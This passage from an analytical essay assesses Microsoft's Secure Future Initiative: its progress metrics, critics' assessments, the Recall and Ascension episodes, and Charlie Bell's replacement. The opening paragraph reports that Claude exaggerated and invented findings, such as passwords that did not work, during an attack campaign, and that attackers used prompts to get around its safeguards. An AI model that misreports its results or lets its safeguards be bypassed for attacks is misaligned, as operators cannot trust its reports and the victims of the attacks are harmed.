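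Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as important as Anthropic suggested. Axios reported that they criticised the company for omitting both the prompts that got around Claude's safeguards and the technical traces that would have helped others investigate. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of the security company SecurityPal, replied that many threat reports leave out such details. The 80–90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, based on records that outsiders could not examine.

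Anthropic's response gives Bell's optimism some support. Because the group used a commercial service, Anthropic could trace its activity, ban its accounts and warn the victims. It also used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved. A provider can see activity that a single victim cannot, but attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no records of that activity with a provider.

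In February 2026 Bell still thought defenders had the advantage. He told HatchWorks that they could use agents to simulate attacks on their own systems and learn what to defend. But that October, eight months after he left the security job, Microsoft warned that attackers had gained the advantage by using AI to work faster and on a larger scale, Coker (2026) reported in Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes agents beginning to automate more of each attack and cutting some stages from days to seconds.

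The company also reported that the public catalogue of vulnerabilities had gained nearly 40,000 entries in the first half of 2026, a pace that would roughly double the annual total. It attributed faster discovery partly to AI, which both researchers and attackers were using. People can fix a flaw once they know about it, so more entries do not necessarily mean that software has become less safe. The danger is the time between discovery and repair. Bell had described this to investors in 2024 as a "foot race" that begins when a company publishes a vulnerability. He thought cloud providers could win it because they can repair their own systems at once, while customers who run their own servers may take months.

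Microsoft's recommended defences had changed less than the attacks. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) reported that the company advised customers to focus on controlling identities and data, even as attackers used AI to automate ransomware. Bell had recommended much the same for AI agents a year earlier.

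## Whether the initiative made Microsoft more secure

Microsoft published progress reports on SFI in September 2024, April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Bell wrote the posts announcing the first two and, according to Chambers's *Microsoft makes ‘steady progress’ with Secure Future Initiative*, the third. The fourth appeared five months after he left the security job. Microsoft had promised quarterly updates, but seven or eight months passed between reports. The reports are good evidence that the company did much of the work Bell had planned, but weaker evidence that attackers now find it harder to break in.

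### What Microsoft reported

The clearest success concerns the signing keys. In March 2024, Microsoft promised to automate the management of its keys and store them in hardware by the end of the year (*Enhancing protection*, 2024). This was one of the few SFI promises with a deadline, and Microsoft apparently met it early. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) reports that the company finished the work for its public and US government clouds by September.

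The table follows four other measures. A dash means that Microsoft's announcement gave no figure.

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked by the standard library | 73% | 90% | 94% | – |
| Phishing-resistant login | Required in production systems | 92% of employee productivity accounts | 99.6% of "employees and devices" | 99.97% of "user/device pairs" |
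| Objectives | – | 5 of 28 near completion, 11 with significant progress | 5 of 28 near completion, 12 with significant progress | 3 at target, 3 near completion, 12 with significant progress |
| "Success rate" in mitigating cloud vulnerabilities faster | – | 73% | 72% | – |

Standard token validation would have kept Storm-0558 out of business email. According to Microsoft's page of results by objective, it is used for 94% of tokens from the company's business identity system. That figure counts tokens rather than services, so a few busy applications could account for most of the total. An attacker with a forged token would look for a service that handles the remaining 6%.

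Phishing-resistant login looks almost complete, but Microsoft's three percentages cannot be compared directly because each used a different count. Microsoft counted accounts in April 2025, *Securing our future* (2025) counted employees and devices, and *Securing our future* (2026) counted pairs of users and devices. For example, a person who signs in from a laptop and a phone has one account but makes two pairs. The improvement is probably still real, since 99.97% leaves few gaps on almost any sensible count.

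These figures may not cover the kind of account that Midnight Blizzard used, which was in a neglected test tenant. Microsoft's removal of unused tenants is more relevant to that attack. The company had removed 5.75 million by September 2024 and 6.3 million by April 2025, and it retired another 560,000 unused and aged tenants by November 2025. It did not say how many unused tenants were left.

Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) showed "significant progress" on 17 of the 28 objectives, only one more than in April. CSO Online's *Microsoft SFI update* explained that the term meant at least 66% done. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) was the first to list any objectives as having reached their target, but its summary did not give the total number of objectives. Microsoft had noted that its objectives might shift as threats changed, so the total may no longer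 have been 28.

In November 2025, Microsoft was still well short of some of the 100% targets from May 2024. Just over 72% of services fully met its standard for security logs, and its programme to reduce highly privileged access was 78% complete. Microsoft gave no numbers for two measures that the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended. It said that stateful validation, which checks a token against a record of those issued, had "high coverage for critical tokens", and that it had partitioned "many key types". Either measure might have protected some of the consumer accounts that Storm-0558 accessed.

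### What the figures can show

Nearly all these figures measure whether Microsoft installed a control, not how often the control stopped an intruder. Microsoft also chose the measures, so it could report the ones that had improved most.

Breach counts would be hard to interpret, because serious intrusions are rare and their number depends partly on how hard attackers try. A company may also miss them, as Microsoft missed Storm-0558 until the State Department alerted it. Better evidence would include the results of outside attempts to break in, or the time Microsoft takes to notice an intruder and repair a flaw.

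Microsoft has published a little evidence of this kind. Early company data reported by CSO Online showed that employees who completed a training programme were 50% less susceptible to phishing, but those employees may have been more careful to begin with. In a 2025 hacking event, outside researchers found 180 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's cloud and AI products, which let the company address them before attackers could use them. That number alone doesn't show whether the products were getting safer, because it also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched.

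Time to mitigation would be a more useful measure, and Bell had promised in November 2023 to halve it for cloud vulnerabilities. In September 2024, Microsoft said only that it had updated its processes to improve the time. In April 2025, it reported a 73% success rate in addressing vulnerabilities within a reduced time, but CIO Dive noted that the company did not specify what that time was.

*Accelerate vulnerability mitigation*, a Microsoft guide for customers, uses the same percentage differently, reporting that the company reduced its mitigation time for 73% of vulnerabilities. That is different from meeting a deadline for 73% of them, and neither figure shows how much the average mitigation time fell. Microsoft did not claim in any of the four announcements that it had met the 50% target, so they do not establish whether Bell kept his promise.

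### The 34,000 engineers

Microsoft's best-known figure for SFI measures effort. Smith told Congress in June 2024 that the company "now" had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the project, according to Miller's *TRANSCRIPT* (2024). That September, Bell wrote that Microsoft had dedicated the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers since the initiative began. In April 2025, he changed the wording to 34,000 engineers "working full-time for 11 months".

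Only the last version gives an amount of work, about 31,000 engineer-years. That is an average of 22,000 engineers working on SFI at any time if the count starts at the launch, 17 months earlier, or 34,000 if it starts at the May 2024 expansion, about 11 months earlier. Bell's phrase "since inception" favours the launch as the starting point, but Smith's testimony favours the expansion.

In November 2025 Microsoft raised the figure to 35,000, although its *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025), published with the same progress report, still gave 34,000. Most of these people were probably existing staff who spent some or all of their time on SFI. Smith told Congress that Microsoft had reassigned employees from across the company, had added 1,600 security engineers that year and would add 800 more posts the next. The effort was very large, but the headcount doesn't measure what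 it achieved.

### Outside assessments

Security experts mostly welcomed the first progress report. In TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* (2024), the analyst Kevin Beaumont called it "a good security transformation start". Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, praised the new lines of accountability. They were judging Microsoft's description of its work, since they had not inspected the systems.

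Alex Stamos of SentinelOne was more critical. He approved of the deputy security chiefs and the performance reviews, but told TechTarget that he had seen no practical, technical or transparency improvements yet. He wanted a detailed account of the Midnight Blizzard breach, which he said Microsoft had announced "with no details". That was too harsh, because in January 2024 Microsoft had described how the attackers got from the test tenant to its executives' email. He also complained that Microsoft had quietly told customers throughout 2024 that the Russians had stolen their information, when a public account could have taught other targets something.

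Microsoft did become more open in one respect. By September 2024 it had begun, as the Board had recommended, to list critical cloud vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue even when customers did not need to act. Of the 1,096 entries it published between January and November 2025, 53 were of this kind.

Smith told Congress that an independent third party would assess Microsoft's progress and report directly to Nadella and a board committee. He did not promise to publish the results, and there appears to be no public independent audit of SFI. Paul Robichaux, a Microsoft specialist who works for the backup company Keepit, wrote in Practical 365 in 2025 that it was "difficult to say from the outside" whether the initiative was working. He still thought Microsoft had clearly invested a great deal in it.

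### Whether Microsoft acted only under pressure

In *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, Uren (2026) argued that Microsoft put security first only when the US government forced it to. He thought highly of Bell, but wrote that even an exceptional manager could not change much while the chief executive and his team were uninterested. He called the 2023 version of SFI "lackluster" and wrote that Microsoft took security seriously only after the Board's report in April 2024, when Bell was briefly able to get things done. The Trump administration has since disbanded the Board and signalled that it does not want strong regulation, so Uren expected Microsoft to give security less priority again.

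The timing partly supports him. Nadella's order to put security above new features came a month after the Board's report. Smith told Congress that Microsoft launched SFI because of what it learned from Storm-0558, expanded it in January 2024 after the Russian attack, and expanded it again after the Board's review. The first two steps came before the Board published its report. But the government had announced the review by August 2023, three months before the launch, so Microsoft was already under pressure. The breaches and the government's response came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

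Uren's argument is more convincing as an explanation of why outside pressure matters. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Smith, said Microsoft supplied an estimated 85% of the federal government's productivity software. Customers who cannot easily leave have little power to punish a supplier for poor security. A regulator or an investigating board can do more, but the Board can no longer check whether Microsoft followed its advice.

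At the hearing, Smith accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report, "without equivocation or hesitation", and apologised to the people affected. He said security was now more important than even the company's work on AI. But The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) observed that he also deflected some of the criticism. That morning ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had reported that Microsoft dismissed an employee's warnings about a flaw that Russian hackers later used in the SolarWinds attacks. Smith complained about the article's timing and said he had not had a chance to read it. The events ProPublica described happened before Bell joined Microsoft, but they were relevant to whether the company's culture had changed.

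Microsoft continued to report progress after the government disbanded the Board. These reports are some evidence against Uren's prediction, though they come from the company itself.

### Recall and the cost of putting security first

Another test of Microsoft's commitment is what it gave up. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Paul Thurrott, a journalist who has long covered Microsoft, rejected the company's claim that SFI was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. He pointed out that the Trustworthy Computing campaign had forced Microsoft to halt development of its core software in 2002, and that SFI had not, though he thought the company seemed sincere. His comparison is a reasonable test of priorities, but it does not settle which effort was larger, because a much bigger company can assign more engineers without stopping its other work.

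Recall, a Windows feature that saves images of a user's screen, was an early test of Nadella's instruction to choose security over new features. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024, 17 days after he gave staff that instruction. The images could include private messages and financial details. Researchers found that someone without administrator access could read the stored screenshots of any user on a PC, and that Recall did little to remove sensitive information, according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*.

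On 7 June, Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) announced that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and that users would have to prove they were present before they could search it. The company also encrypted the search index and made Recall decrypt its images only after the user signed in. On 13 June it cancelled the broad release planned for the following week and limited the first preview to volunteer testers. *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture on Windows 11 Copilot+ PCs* describes a later version that users could remove entirely.

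Thompson and Smith both brought up Recall in Congress, Thompson as a cause for concern and Smith as an example of the new culture. Thompson had a point because Microsoft had announced a product that broke its own rule of turning protections on by default, and outsiders had to find the problems. Smith had one too, since Microsoft then delayed a feature it was using to sell a new line of PCs. Nadella's memo may have made that decision easier, though the public criticism would have put pressure on the company anyway.

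### Wyden's complaints and the SharePoint attacks

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, argued that Microsoft was still leaving its customers exposed. In July 2023 he had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), CISA and the Justice Department to hold the company responsible for Storm-0558, and requested the Board's review. In a second letter to the FTC, Wyden (2025) accused Microsoft of "gross cybersecurity negligence" over a ransomware attack on Ascension, a large hospital group.

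The attack began in February 2024, when a contractor clicked on a malicious search result. The intruders then took over privileged accounts with a technique called Kerberoasting, which exploits Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts. Any signed-in user can request a ticket for a service, and the system encrypts part of that ticket with a key based on the service account's password. An intruder can copy the ticket and test password guesses against it elsewhere, without causing any failed logins. Each guess is quick to test if the ticket is encrypted with RC4, a method from the 1980s. Windows supported a stronger method but still accepted RC4 by default. The intruders spread ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

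The attack itself is weak evidence about SFI, since the intruders got in before the May 2024 expansion and exploited a default setting that was much older. Microsoft's response is better evidence. Wyden's staff raised the problem with senior Microsoft officials in July 2024. In October Microsoft published a post on how to prevent the attack and said it was working on an update to disable RC4. Wyden wrote that the post was highly technical and appeared on a Friday afternoon in an obscure part of the company's website, and that the update had still not arrived 11 months later.

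Customers could protect themselves by changing the settings or using passwords of at least 14 characters, so Microsoft was not solely responsible. Turning off RC4, an old encryption method, can also stop older equipment from working. But Nadella had told staff in his memo that security might have to come before support for older systems. Sixteen months later, Microsoft had not yet made that choice for RC4.

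The progress figures would not have shown this problem, because most of them cover Microsoft's own accounts, networks and code. The company also strengthened some defaults for customers, and by November 2025 it required multifactor authentication for all users of Azure, its cloud platform. But Wyden was writing about Windows software that organisations run on their own networks, where old settings can stay in place for years.

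He also mentioned attacks in July 2025 on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had reportedly exploited a flaw in it to steal sensitive documents from US agencies and companies. Wyden blamed "yet another Microsoft cybersecurity lapse" in a single sentence and did not explain what the lapse was. A new vulnerability would not by itself prove that SFI had failed, since Smith had told Congress that the work would never be complete. The case against SFI would be stronger if Microsoft had known about the flaw and been slow to fix it, or had issued a fix that did not work. On Wyden's account alone, the attacks show that serious harm continued well into the programme, but not whether better work under SFI would have prevented it.

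More broadly, Wyden complained that Microsoft profits by selling security products to customers who need protection from flaws in its other software. He compared the company to "an arsonist selling firefighting services". Selling these products does not prove that Microsoft neglects security on purpose, and it can lose business after a major breach. But critics interpreted Bell's departure with the same concern in mind.

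### Bell's replacement

Nadella announced the change in February 2026. He wrote that he and Bell had been planning it "for some time", because Bell wanted to stop leading an organisation and work as an individual engineer. Bell would still report to Nadella and would work with Scott Guthrie and Mala Anand on the quality of Microsoft's products. Bell gave a similar explanation, writing that his LinkedIn title had been just "engineer" for most of his time as an executive and that he was excited to regain it along with "all the rights and privileges", according to GeekWire.

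His successor, Hayete Gallot, came from Google Cloud, where she was president of customer experience. She had previously spent more than 15 years at Microsoft in engineering and sales. Nadella credited her with helping to build Windows and Office and with leading sales strategy. Nadella also appointed Ales Holecek, an experienced engineering leader, as chief architect for security under her.

Uren objected to how Nadella introduced Gallot, though he did not dispute that Bell wanted to move. He feared that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure. Nadella's examples of "great momentum in security" were progress with Security Copilot agents, adoption of the data protection product Purview, and customer growth. Uren exaggerated when he wrote that the message contained nothing about the importance of actual security, since Nadella called security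 a core priority and praised Bell for rallying the company behind SFI.

The commercial emphasis was also less new than Uren suggested. Since 2021, the main purpose of Bell's organisation had been to develop security products, and Nadella had taken overall responsibility for Microsoft's own security in 2024. Gallot's appointment is therefore weak evidence that the engineering work would suffer, especially because the chief information security officer's deputies already worked inside the product groups.
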